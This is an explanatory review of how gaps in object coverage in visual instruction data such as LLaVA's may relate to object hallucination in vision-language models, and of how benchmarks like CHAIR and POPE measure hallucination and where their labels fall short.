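# Object coverage in visual instruction data and hallucination in vision-language models

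## What are visual instruction data, and what is object hallucination?

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about images in text. Developers train it to do this with visual instruction data, which are images paired with questions or requests and example answers. Object hallucination is a well-known mistake in which these models say that an object is in an image when it is not. One suspected cause is the instruction data, because the questions are mostly about the main objects in each image and everyday categories. A model trained on these data may get little practice with anything else.

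### Three parts, two stages of training

Much of the research on this suspicion uses LLaVA, an open model, or its successor, LLaVA-1.5. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which links two existing networks, an image encoder and a language model. The image encoder is CLIP, which had already learned from pairs of images and texts. It turns a photograph into a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v$. The language model is Vicuna, an open chatbot. The connector between them in LLaVA is a single matrix, $W$. Multiplying gives $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$, a set of vectors of the same size as the ones Vicuna uses for words, so Vicuna receives the picture as if it were a series of extra words next to the question.

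CLIP and Vicuna were already trained, so Liu and colleagues only needed to make them work together. In the first stage, feature alignment, they froze both networks and trained only $W$, on 595,000 captioned images. The model had to reproduce each caption when asked for a brief description. To keep the pairs varied, they skipped noun phrases that occurred fewer than three times in the source collection, and where a phrase occurred more than a hundred times, they took a random hundred of its captions. They describe no such balancing for the second stage, instruction tuning, in which they trained both $W$ and Vicuna on 158,000 instruction examples and kept CLIP frozen.

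The training objective in both stages is to make the model answer probable:

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct},<i}, X_{a,<i})$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $X_{\text{instruct}}$ the question or request, $X_a$ the answer and $x_i$ the token (a word or piece of a word) that the model must predict next. Only the answer tokens count toward the loss, the error that training reduces. If a photograph contains a bicycle and no answer mentions it, ignoring the bicycle does not directly increase the loss.

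The second stage strongly affects how the model behaves. On a test of 90 questions about 30 photographs, LLaVA scored 85.1 with the full instruction data and 21.5 without instruction tuning. These scores are relative to a text-only GPT-4 that worked from written descriptions of the same pictures. Other developers mostly followed the same order of training. *Vision-Language Instruction Tuning* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2023) lists about sixty models in a table, and roughly three quarters of them go through feature alignment before instruction tuning.

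### How GPT-4 wrote questions about pictures it had not seen

LLaVA's photographs come from COCO (Common Objects in Context). Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, collected 328,000 pictures, mostly from Flickr and mostly of cluttered everyday scenes. They searched for pairs like "dog + car" because a search for "dog" alone tends to return portraits of dogs. The labels cover only some of the objects in these scenes. Lin and colleagues voted on candidate categories, partly by how common each was, and removed those for which 5,000 instances would have been hard to find. They settled on 91 categories, of which the standard labelled release covers 80.

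The captions narrow object coverage further. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) gathered five captions from paid workers for each photograph in the main collection. They told the workers to describe all the important parts of the scene and to leave out "unimportant details", which favors captions that name the main objects and omit the rest.

Liu and colleagues then gave a text-only GPT-4 the captions and the object boxes (a category name and four coordinates for each labelled object), along with a few hand-written examples to imitate. GPT-4 wrote 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning. It was given no photographs, although the prompt told it to answer as if it could see them.

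In one of their published examples, people are packing a black SUV in an underground garage, with a bicycle off to one side. All five captions mention the vehicle, and none mentions the bicycle. The twelve labelled boxes do include it, along with three people, four cars, two backpacks and two suitcases. Going by the box coordinates, the bicycle's box takes up about 0.4% of the picture and the SUV's takes up 28%. GPT-4's conversation has three questions, about the type of vehicle, where it is parked and what the people are doing, all answerable from the captions alone. GPT-4 mentions the bicycle once, in the detailed description.

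The prompt for the conversations helps explain this. The version Liu and colleagues published presents the image to GPT-4 as five sentences, and their two published sample conversations also start from captions without boxes. In one sample, the captions mention a movie theater, a hotel for dogs and a red fire hydrant deep in snow. The questions are about the hydrant, the sidewalk beside it and the hard winter, but none are about the theater.

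An object could enter LLaVA's data if a caption writer named it, or if it belonged to one of COCO's 80 categories and GPT-4 picked it from the list of boxes. A sign on the garage wall that met neither condition could enter only if GPT-4 guessed that it was there. GPT-4 also had no way to catch errors in the text it received. In the garage picture, one box labelled "backpack" and one labelled "suitcase" coincide almost exactly, so they probably mark a single bag. GPT-4's description counts two backpacks and two suitcases. If the boxes do mark one bag, the training answer reports an object that is not in the picture.

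Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *To See is to Believe*, made much the same objection to this method, that a writer that can't see the image omits important details and gets some colors and locations wrong. They had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write new questions and answers for COCO photographs. For a picture of a child at a table, the questions in LLaVA's data are about whether the child is a boy or a girl and what she is doing. GPT-4V's answers also mention a wineglass, a vase of flowers, wine bottles and a stove in the background. This example illustrates the difference but doesn't measure it, because Wang and colleagues chose it to support their argument.

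LLaVA-1.5's instruction set of about 665,000 examples combines LLaVA's generated conversations with question sets that other researchers had written for older benchmarks.

### Reporting what is absent, missing what is present

The term "object hallucination" is older than these models. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, applied it to captioning systems that mentioned objects that weren't in the picture, such as a bench under a woman talking on her phone or a fork beside a plate of broccoli. Their measure, CHAIR, counts how many of the objects named in a caption are absent from the image. Researchers still use it, together with POPE, a later test made up of yes-or-no questions about whether named objects are present. LLaVA had this problem from the start. When Liu and colleagues showed it a fridge that held yogurt and, separately, strawberries,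 and asked whether there was strawberry-flavored yogurt, it said yes. Work on the problem continues with *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026), which is about diagnosing and reducing such errors.

COCO labels motorcycles and marks none in the garage photograph, so a model that reports one there has hallucinated an object. A model that answers "no" when asked whether there is a bicycle has made the opposite error, a miss, which means failing to report or denying an object that is in the image. Misses are harder to identify in free text. Captions are summaries, as Rohrbach and colleagues pointed out, so a one-line caption that leaves out the bicycle is hardly wrong. A miss is clear when someone asks about the object directly or asks for a full list.

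According to the literature review in *Mirage Probes* (2026), research on hallucination in vision-language models has mainly studied the first error, asserting content that the image does not contain. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls the two errors fabrication and omission. A model fabricates when it reports a sink in a picture with only a toilet, and omits when it denies the spoon in a person's hand. Reducing one error can increase the other. Si, Yin and colleagues tested a known remedy on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, contrasting the model's output for the real image with its output for a distorted copy. Omissions fell but fabrications rose, most of all when the questions named absent objects that often accompany the ones in the picture. A change that makes a model more likely to say yes tends to have this effect, so it helps to check which of the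 two errors a proposed fix reduced.

### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

The claim that visual instruction data neglect some objects can refer to non-primary objects or to rare ones. A primary object dominates its image by size, position or role, and a short caption would name it. All other objects in the image are non-primary, including small, partly hidden and background ones. A rare object belongs to a category that seldom appears in the dataset, even if the object is large in its own image. Researchers call the few categories that make up most of a dataset its head, and the many that each appear seldom its tail.

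Rarity in this sense depends on the dataset. Hair dryers are ordinary objects, but according to *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation and Tiny Object Detection* (2021), they are COCO's smallest category, with about 600 instances compared with nearly 800,000 for people. Examples with cars and hair dryers can cover all four combinations. The two car examples come from the garage photograph, and the two hair dryer examples are invented.

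| | Primary object | Non-primary object |
|---|---|---|
| **Common category** | The SUV that people are packing | A car parked some way behind it |
| **Rare category** | A hair dryer in the hand of someone drying their hair | A hair dryer on a bathroom wall, in a photo whose caption names the sink and the mirror |

LVIS, a relabelling of COCO's photographs with more than a thousand categories, separates salience from frequency. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, repeatedly sent annotators back to each image to mark an object of a category that nobody had yet marked. Annotators marked obvious objects first and incidental ones later, which is an ordering by salience. Frequency is the number of training images in which a category appears, with 1 to 10 counted as rare, 11 to 100 as common, and more than 100 as frequent. In the finished version, 337 of the 1,203 categories are rare,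 according to *MosaicFusion* (2023).

An object can be rare in the data and still usually be mentioned when it appears. Chen and colleagues found that caption writers are likely to mention an elephant if there is one, and they note that elephant pictures are somewhat rare. The parked cars in the garage are the reverse case, because cars are very common but no caption mentions these. Fixing one problem may therefore not fix the other. New questions about background objects might be almost entirely about more cars, chairs and people, which would leave rare objects as rare as before. Extra photographs of hair dryers might all be close-ups, which would teach the model nothing about hair dryers in the background.

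In practice the gaps overlap. Gupta and colleagues found that objects in LVIS tend to be smaller than those in COCO, so moving to the longer list of categories also changes how prominent the objects are. If a model struggles with the longer list, the cause might be the objects' size, their rarity or both.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Object coverage is the share of the objects present in the images, or of the object categories in the world, that the text of the instruction data mentions. The weaker claim about coverage is that models do worse on objects the data cover poorly, and the stronger claim is that filling these gaps removes the errors.

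Song, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, offer evidence for both claims. They found that LLaVA-1.5's failures on POPE and on MME, a broader benchmark, lie further toward the tail of its training data than its correct answers do, which supports the weak claim. Retraining the model on rebalanced data raised its average score over eleven benchmarks by 4.36% in relative terms. This result bears only loosely on the strong claim, because an average over general tests doesn't directly measure object hallucination.

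The weak claim could easily be true even if the strong one is false. Models might fail on rare objects because those objects are often small and the image encoder extracts too little from a few pixels. In that case, adding new questions would not change what LLaVA's encoder extracts, because the encoder stayed frozen during instruction tuning. A model can also recognize things that are missing from its instruction data. LLaVA recognized Elon Musk in a photograph although he appears nowhere in its alignment or instruction data, and Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's earlier training data may have included him.

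The claim also fits one of the two errors better than the other. It is easy to see why a model that has never had to answer a question about a bicycle in the background might deny that one is there. It is much less obvious why the same gap would lead it to report a motorcycle that isn't there, and anyone making the strong claim about hallucination has to explain this.

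## How are gaps in object coverage measured, and how large are they?

Object coverage can fall short across a whole dataset, as when few examples involve a hair dryer, or within one image, as when a bicycle is visible but no question asks about it. The two kinds of gap have to be counted separately. Song and colleagues analyzed coverage across LLaVA-1.5's instruction data in some detail. The few published counts for single images come from captions and older question sets.

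### An index from objects to examples

Song and colleagues extracted four kinds of item, which they call entities, from the training examples. The first was nouns, which they found by running a grammar parser over the text. The second was objects. They had a language model, LLaMA 3, list the objects the text seemed to mention, then gave this list, the nouns and the image to GroundingDINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt, and kept what it found. The third was pairs of objects found in the same image. The fourth was phrases used to ask for something, such as "what color", "how many" and "please provide", which they extracted with LLaMA 3.

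Song and colleagues next listed the examples that contain each entity, much as a book's index lists the pages for each word. They call this step reverse indexing. The number of examples containing an entity $e$ is its frequency, $N_e$. They then set a frequency threshold for each kind of entity, with the head above it and the tail below. They later used the same index to see where the model's wrong answers fell and to rebalance the data for retraining.

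For example, an invented dataset has four examples, all of which show a man. One also shows a dog, one a kite and one a hair dryer. The index links "man" to four examples and each of the other objects to one. With a threshold of two examples, "man" is in the head, and "dog", "kite" and "hair dryer" are in the tail.

### What the percentages count

For LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 examples, Song and colleagues reported these figures:

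| Kind of entity | Threshold | Share of distinct entities in the tail | Share of examples the tail accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 120 | 98.7% | 10.0% |
| Objects | 304 | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| Object pairs | 24 | 92.7% | 25.0% |
| Question types | 4,895 | 99.6% | 10.0% |
| Average | | 97.25% | 13.75% |

The 98.0% for objects means that 98 of every 100 distinct object names in the index are in the tail, regardless of how often each name occurs. In the invented dataset, the figure would be 75%, or three names out of four.

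The 10.0% is harder to interpret, because Song and colleagues call it the percentage of "tail data instances" and give no formula. In the invented dataset, three of the four examples (75%) contain a tail object, but tail objects account for only three of the seven matches between objects and examples (43%), and the man accounts for the other four. The 10.0% seems more likely to be a share of matches, because the distribution consists of the counts $N_e$. If so, many more than 10% of the training examples may contain a tail object next to a common one.

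The shares in the last column are also round numbers, 10% for three kinds of entity and 25% for pairs, so Song and colleagues probably fixed them in advance and then calculated the thresholds. If so, the average of 13.75% mostly reflects their choice of shares. The data do show how many names it takes to make up such a small share, which for objects is the least frequent 98%. The average of 97.25% is less useful here because it mixes objects with question types.

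The thresholds seem to be numbers of examples, so an object is in the tail if it appears in fewer than about 304. Song and colleagues describe the threshold as a position in the ranking, but that can't be right for pairs. There are hundreds of thousands of pairs, so a cut at position 24 would leave almost none in the head, but 7.3% are there according to the table.

The limit of 304 is high for a tail by other standards. In LVIS, a category with more than 100 training images is frequent. *MosaicFusion* lists 405 frequent and 461 common LVIS categories in addition to the rare ones. An object in 200 examples could be frequent under the LVIS rule and still belong to Song and colleagues' tail. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026), which also analyzes LLaVA-1.5's data, defines the tail as the least frequent 20% of COCO's categories. The tail can therefore be 98%, 28% or 20% of the categories,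 depending on the cutoff and the list of categories used.

A continuous score avoids the need for a line. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), on driving scenes, defines the rarity of an element as

$$r(e) = \log \frac{N + \alpha}{n_e + \alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $n_e$ the number that contain the element, and $\alpha$ a constant that keeps extreme values in check. As a rough illustration with Song and colleagues' numbers, using natural logarithms and ignoring $\alpha$, "man" appears about 56,000 times in 665,000 examples and scores 2.5. An object in 304 examples scores 7.7, and one in three examples scores 12.3. To rate a whole image, the method adds up the scores of its elements and then corrects for how many objects there are. Without the correction, a crowded street full of ordinary cars could outscore a quiet one with something truly unusual in it.

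Gupta and colleagues point out that categories in natural images follow a Zipfian distribution, with a few very common and most scarce, and that annotating more images keeps uncovering new rare categories. Even a complete and accurate description of every photograph in COCO would therefore have a long tail, so none of the numbers above is enough by itself to show that the instruction data neglect rare objects. Testing whether question writers pass over certain objects requires comparing how often they mention an object with how often it appears in the images.

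### Coverage within one image

The simplest such comparison divides the objects asked about by the objects annotated:

$$C_i = \frac{|Q_i \cap O_i|}{|O_i|}$$

$O_i$ is the set of annotated objects in image $i$, and $Q_i$ is the set of objects that the image's questions and answers are about.

In an invented example, a photograph of a kitchen has 12 annotated objects: a woman, a cake, a table, a chair, an oven, a sink, a toaster, a clock, a spoon, a kettle, a window and a towel. The four questions about it in the training data ask what the woman is holding (a cake), whether the cake is round or square, whether she is standing or sitting, and whether she looks happy. They involve only the woman and the cake, so coverage is 2/12, or about 17%. Four questions about four different objects would have given 33%.

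The result depends heavily on the labels, and a short list of labels makes the questions look more complete than they are. COCO's 80 categories include the first nine of these objects but not the kettle, window or towel, so the same four questions would cover 2 of 9 labeled objects, or 22%. If an annotator also marked the plates, cupboards and other objects, for a total of 24, coverage would fall to 8%.

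Measured coverage also depends on whether one counts individual objects or categories. In LLaVA's garage example, GPT-4's three questions were about the SUV and the people packing it. These questions covered four of the twelve labelled boxes (33%), but two of the five labelled categories (40%). When counting by category, a question about the SUV also counts all the parked cars as covered.

The formula gives a towel in the corner the same weight as the woman in the middle. Measuring coverage of non-primary objects alone would mean leaving the primary ones out of both sets, and the kitchen would then score 0/10. Doing this at scale requires a rule for non-primary objects that a program can apply. *MINER* (2026), a paper on finding easily overlooked objects in cluttered images, provides one. It keeps the categories that appear exactly once in an image and discards any object whose outline covers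 more than 5% of the picture. It uses outlines because bounding boxes overstate the area of long or irregular objects. *MINER* calls the remaining objects "rare", although they may be common in the dataset. In the garage, this rule would select the bicycle but not the cars parked in the background, because the picture contains four cars.

### The counts that exist

Nobody seems to have published the share of objects in an image that LLaVA-1.5's instruction data mentions. The nearest equivalent is a figure for captions from *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (Ferraro, Mostafazadeh et al., 2015), which used 500 Flickr photographs that paid workers had labelled densely. The photographs had 8.04 main labelled objects on average, and a caption mentioned 2.7 of them, or about a third. The survey presents this as a rough estimate. It is still relevant to LLaVA because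 GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's training conversations from captions, although the five captions for an image may together name more objects than a single caption does.

In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) compared COCO's captions with its object labels for 73 categories and calculated how often the captions leave out an object in each category when it is in the image. In one example, two photographs each contain a bicycle, but annotators mentioned it in only one. Captions mentioned the most neglected category about half as often as it appeared. This gap looks smaller than the one Ferraro and colleagues found, probably because COCO labels fewer things in each picture and has more captions that could mention them. In many categories, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium in size, which supports the idea that captions leave out non-primary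 objects in particular.

Questions name even fewer objects than captions do. *Generating Natural Questions About an Image* (Mostafazadeh, Misra and colleagues, 2016) compared several sets of annotations for the same 5,000 COCO photographs. Captions mentioned the largest share of the labelled objects. Two question-answering sets, one of them VQA, mentioned smaller shares, and the paper explains that in these sets the object is often the answer. A program that searched only the questions about the invented kitchen would likewise find the woman but miss the cake, which appears once in an answer and once as "it".

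The number of questions per image also limits how many objects the data can cover. *VQA* (2015) has 614,163 questions for 204,721 COCO photographs, or three per photograph. A later version, which supplied part of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, has 5.4 questions per image, according to Song and colleagues. If a photograph contains about 20 objects and each question is about a different one, 5.4 questions cover roughly a quarter of them. The share would be higher if some questions were about two objects, and lower if several were about the same object.

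*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced a related dataset of commonsense questions about images, each with an answer and a written reason for it. A question, its answer and its reason together mention about two objects on average, mostly people. The dataset has fewer than three questions per image, so the texts mention at most five or six objects per image on average, counting repeats, which are common. The writers referred to cars more often than ties, even though the images contain more ties. Because ties are common, though usually not the main object in an image, a dataset-wide count of common objects would not show that people rarely ask about them.

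Visual Genome was an attempt to be far more thorough. In *Connecting Language and Vision Using Crowdsourced Dense Image Annotations*, Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016) collected an average of 42 short descriptions of regions, 21 objects and 17 questions for each of 108,249 photographs. With 17 questions for 21 objects, coverage could be high, but they did not report how many of the objects the questions reach. Their method favored larger objects, because while some workers wrote questions about the whole image, others wrote them about selected regions, which had to be larger than 5,000 pixels. The bicycle in the garage, at 0.4% of the picture, would take up about 1,200 pixels of a 640 by 480 photograph.

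Some developers leave small objects out on purpose to improve the quality of their data. *X-LLaVA* (2024) built instruction data in three languages from 23,496 Visual Genome photographs and chose only those with three to ten main objects, because with more than ten, the questions tended to be about tiny or insignificant objects.

Changing the instructions given to annotators can reduce some of the gaps in captions. In an experiment in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), annotators wrote captions of at least 50 words for 50 COCO photographs, instead of the usual minimum of eight. They counted objects and described positions about twice as often, but none of them wrote a negation, such as a statement that something is missing from the scene.

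### Where the counts go wrong

Synonyms distort both kinds of count. Suppose 400 examples contain a motorcycle, and 250 of them call it a motorcycle and 150 a motorbike. Unless the two names are merged, both fall below the threshold of 304, and one fairly common object is counted as two tail objects. Song and colleagues' list of the 20 most frequent objects has separate entries for "man", "guy man" and "person", so they apparently did little merging. Within an image, an object labelled "refrigerator" will seem uncovered if the question calls it a "fridge".

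Visual Genome and LVIS handle synonyms using WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words with the same meaning. Matching words to WordNet introduces other errors. Krishna and colleagues found that WordNet's most common sense of "table" is a table of data, and they wrote rules by hand for the 30 most frequent mistakes of this sort. When they checked the mapping of objects, its precision was 88%, so about one in eight assignments was still wrong. An object can also have several correct labels that aren't synonyms, such as Gupta and colleagues' example of a toy deer, which is both a toy and a deer.

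Song and colleagues' lists also contain many words that aren't objects. Their 20 most frequent objects include "photo", "image", "left" and "right", and "left, right" is the fourth most frequent pair, so the check with GroundingDINO didn't filter these out. Among the nouns, "word", "question" and "phrase" are near the top, almost certainly because so many examples include the request to answer "using a single word or phrase". The most frequent noun is "image", with about 627,000 occurrences. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* gives a similar number, roughly 625,000, for the examples that come with a picture, so the parser may have counted the marker that stands for the picture. These words add to the head without representing anything in the photographs. The tail contains fragments such as "hyde", "ema" and "Stobark", which Song and colleagues list as tail nouns for a test picture of a dump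 truck. It is hard to say how much of the 98.7% consists of such fragments.

The detector may also make rare objects look rarer than they are. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the best detectors of the time did poorly on categories with few training examples. GroundingDINO is newer and accepts any word as a prompt, but Song and colleagues give no error rate for it. If it misses half the appearances of an unusual tool, the tool's count is half what it should be. False detections raise the count, and even a few can matter for an object that appears only three times.

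Human annotators are an imperfect standard because they overlook small objects. *An Empirical Study on Leveraging Scene Graphs for Visual Question Answering* (2019) compared human-made and detector-made lists of objects and relations as aids to answering questions. The human lists were better overall, but the detector's were better for questions about numbers. The paper suggests that this is because detectors easily pick up smaller objects, while people concentrate on salient ones. If so, human labels omit many of the non-primary objects that a coverage count is meant to find, and coverage measured against those labels is too high.

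Visual Genome's workers extracted its object labels from region descriptions, so the labels omit any object that nobody described. *GQA* (2019), a question set built on these labels, acknowledges that they can't guarantee full coverage. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey, found that the answers to 53% of Visual Genome's questions do not appear among the labels for their images. Many of those answers are reasons, times or numbers, so the figure is not a rate of missing objects. The number of labeled objects per image is also uncertain. Krishna and colleagues give 21, while another survey, *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022), gives 35, perhaps from a later release. Questions about four objects would cover 19% of the labeled objects in an image with 21 and 11% in an image with 35.

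LVIS deliberately leaves many objects unlabelled, because labelling more than a thousand categories in every photograph would have taken too much work. Gupta and colleagues instead made what they call a federated dataset. For each category, they marked every instance in one set of images and confirmed that there were none in another set. In all other images, the category's status is unknown. They also limited each of the most common categories to 1% of the images. A photograph full of people may therefore have no label for a person, so measuring coverage as a share of its labelled objects would give a meaningless result. LVIS is better suited to measuring coverage one category at a time, for example by counting how many of the images with a confirmed hair dryer have a question about it.

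Several examples can also share one image. According to *THRONE* (2024), the original LLaVA data have 157,712 examples but only 81,479 photographs. An object counted in two examples may be one object in one picture, so a model trains on fewer different instances of it than the frequency suggests.

A training example can show an object without mentioning it, or mention it without asking about it. A description of the garage that includes the bicycle gives a model some practice in naming bicycles, but none in answering whether there is one. Song and colleagues' object count does not separate objects that are visible, mentioned or asked about. GroundingDINO looks for words taken from text, so an object that no training text names can't enter the index. But the index can include objects that a question doesn't ask about. In their published test examples, it lists a rock wall for a question about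 whether a photograph shows the wild or a zoo, and couches for a question about which princess is on a phone's screen. If they indexed the training data in the same way, some of the examples they count for a tail object never ask about it, and the gap in what the questions ask about is wider than the table suggests.

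## How is object hallucination measured, and do the tests reach rare objects?

Linking gaps in object coverage to hallucination also requires measuring hallucination. Researchers either check whether the objects a model names in its descriptions are in the image, or ask the model whether a particular object is there. Most of these tests take their correct answers from COCO's labels, which limits how well they measure hallucination of rare and background objects.

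### CHAIR checks what a caption names

CHAIR, Rohrbach and colleagues' measure, works on whatever a model writes about an image. A program searches each caption for the names of COCO's 80 categories and their synonyms, then compares the matches with the image's labels and human-written captions. It computes two scores, both better when lower:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

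Suppose a model captions two photographs. In the first caption it names a car, a man, a suitcase and a motorcycle, but the photograph has no motorcycle. In the second it names four objects, all present. One of the eight named objects is absent, so $\text{CHAIR}_I$ is 12.5%, and one of the two captions contains a hallucination, so $\text{CHAIR}_S$ is 50%.

Small changes in the wording of a request can change these scores considerably. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave the original LLaVA two requests with nearly the same meaning. When they asked for "a short caption", 10.5% of the objects it named were absent from the image, compared with 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description". Its answers to the second request were also longer, averaging 91 words instead of 64. MultiModal-GPT, another 2023 model, scored slightly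 worse than LLaVA with the first request and slightly better with the second.

CHAIR also doesn't penalize a model for leaving out objects. *THRONE* points out that a model could get a perfect score by naming one correct object in the whole dataset and writing "a natural scene" for every other image. AMBER, a newer test, also measures omissions. According to *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026), it has 1,004 images with 337 types of object, and its Cover score is the percentage of an image's annotated objects that the description mentions.

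Whether an older or a newer model looks better on AMBER can depend on the score. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much newer open model. About the same share of the objects they named were absent from the images (7.7% and 7.6%), but LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 52% of the annotated objects (the Cover score) and Qwen3-VL mentioned 75%. Qwen3-VL also wrote about three times as much, and 60% of its descriptions contained at least one hallucination, against 36% for LLaVA-1.5.

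Matching words is also an unreliable way to find objects. CHAIR, for example, counts "toilet seat" as a chair. Wang and Lai looked for three such mistakes in the COCO results: counting the color orange as a fruit, counting verb forms such as "seated" as objects, and counting objects that the caption says are absent, as in "no dog". These mistakes accounted for 127 of the 440 hallucinations that CHAIR found in Qwen3-VL's captions, but only 9 of the 431 it found in LLaVA-1.5's. Comparing the raw counts would therefore make Qwen3-VL, the newer model, look worse than it is.

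### POPE asks yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid both the parsing and the dependence on length. They picked 500 COCO photographs with more than three labelled objects and wrote six questions about each, in the form "Is there a car in the image?" Three are about labelled objects, so the right answer is yes. The other three are negative questions, and POPE comes in three versions that choose the absent objects differently:

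- **Random:** any three categories that have no label in the image.
- **Popular:** the three most frequent categories in the whole dataset that have no label in the image.
- **Adversarial:** the three unlabelled categories that most often appear together with the objects in the image.

For LLaVA's garage photograph, a question might be about a giraffe in the random version, a chair in the popular version and a truck in the adversarial version. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, answered 89% of questions correctly in the random version, 81% in the popular one and 74% in the adversarial one.

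Each version has 1,500 questions of each kind, so a model that always says yes gets an accuracy of 50%. POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are correct) with recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). Always saying yes gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.667$$

A model that always answers yes on POPE has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 score of about 67 out of 100. Always answering no gives the same accuracy but an F1 of zero. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question in the popular and adversarial versions, and its F1 was 66.67 on both. The original LLaVA answered yes at least 95% of the time, and its F1 was between 67 and 69.

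LLaVA nearly always answers yes, which weakens one of the arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues concluded that POPE is more stable than CHAIR because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 across four wordings of the question, while $\text{CHAIR}_I$ ranged from 10.5 to 18.8 across four wordings of the caption request. But a model that nearly always says yes will score about 67 however the question is phrased, so LLaVA was a poor choice for this check.

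F1 also combines the two errors that matter here, reporting absent objects and missing present ones. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 newer open models. Going by POPE's labels and averaging over its three versions, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO wrongly said yes to 311 of the 1,500 negative questions and missed 61 of the 1,500 labelled objects. PaliGemma-3B wrongly said yes to only 46 but missed 340. Despite these differences, their F1 scores were 88.8 and 85.7. Anyone using POPE to test a claim about coverage should look at the two error counts separately.

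### Eighty categories, with some labels missing

POPE barely tests rare objects because COCO's list has few of them. Its questions can cover hair dryers but not kettles or towels, so a model could fail on those and thousands of rarer objects without lowering its score. The popular version narrows the range further by choosing the most frequent absent categories, and the adversarial version probably does too, because common objects appear alongside almost everything.

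The second limitation is that POPE can wrongly count a background object as absent, because it treats a category as absent if it has no label in the image. COCO's annotators missed few categories. *THRONE* cites a figure of about 99% for how often a category that is present has at least one label. But the missing labels affect some of POPE's questions more than others. A person or a chair is more likely than a giraffe to be in the background without a label, and the popular and adversarial versions deliberately ask about such common objects.

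Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck all 500 photographs and agree on whether each object was present, absent or impossible to determine. The questions whose answer is yes are the same in all three versions.

| POPE's answer | Version | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All three | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | Random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No | Popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | Adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

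Their examples of wrong "no" labels all involve non-primary objects. The original annotators had overlooked people in the background or behind glass, chairs partly hidden by a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in some coleslaw. A model that correctly answered yes for any of these would have been marked as hallucinating. Such labels are rare, but strong models also make few errors. In the popular version of POPE, 39 negative questions (2.6%) are mislabeled, and PaliGemma2-10B gave only 39 yes answers that were marked wrong. The two sets of 39 may not overlap much, but label errors can be as numerous as the errors POPE is meant to count.

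The incorrect "yes" labels mostly involve lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, parsley labelled as broccoli and a kite labelled as an umbrella. Models that agreed with these labels were marked correct. After the corrections, the number of wrong "yes" answers in the random version almost doubled for most models, with InternVL2.5-26B's rising from 60 to 111.

Neuhaus and Hein then recalculated the scores without the ambiguous questions. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The larger model answers yes less often and had 254 misses under POPE's original labels. Only 78 remained, since many of the objects counted as missed were absent or debatable. This may be the more serious flaw for the study of coverage, because a cautious model can seem to overlook many objects when it is really rejecting bad labels.

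Free-text tests have the same problem. *SAVAA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AMBER, a description of a beach with small rocks scattered on it. The rocks are visible, but nobody had annotated them, so the rule counted "rocks" as a hallucination. This can happen more often when a model describes the background more fully.

### How recent models score

Zhang and colleagues also report POPE scores for three newer models, averaged over questions about COCO and two other image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA. The figures below are for the models as released, without the paper's proposed method. The last column shows the share of absent objects that the model wrongly identified as present, calculated from the reported accuracy and recall.

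| Model | Version | Accuracy | F1 | Wrong yes to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Random | 93.2 | 93.1 | 5% |
| | Popular | 88.5 | 88.8 | 14% |
| | Adversarial | 84.1 | 85.2 | 23% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Random | 91.0 | 91.1 | 11% |
| | Popular | 82.9 | 84.4 | 27% |
| | Adversarial | 78.7 | 81.3 | 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Random | 91.3 | 91.6 | 11% |
| | Popular | 86.0 | 87.2 | 22% |
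| | Adversarial | 80.2 | 82.7 | 33% |

All three models answered "no" for between 6% and 9% of the labelled objects, and almost all the differences between versions of the test come from the negative questions. The newer InternVL3.5 (2025) did worse than LLaVA-NeXT (2024) on the popular and adversarial versions.

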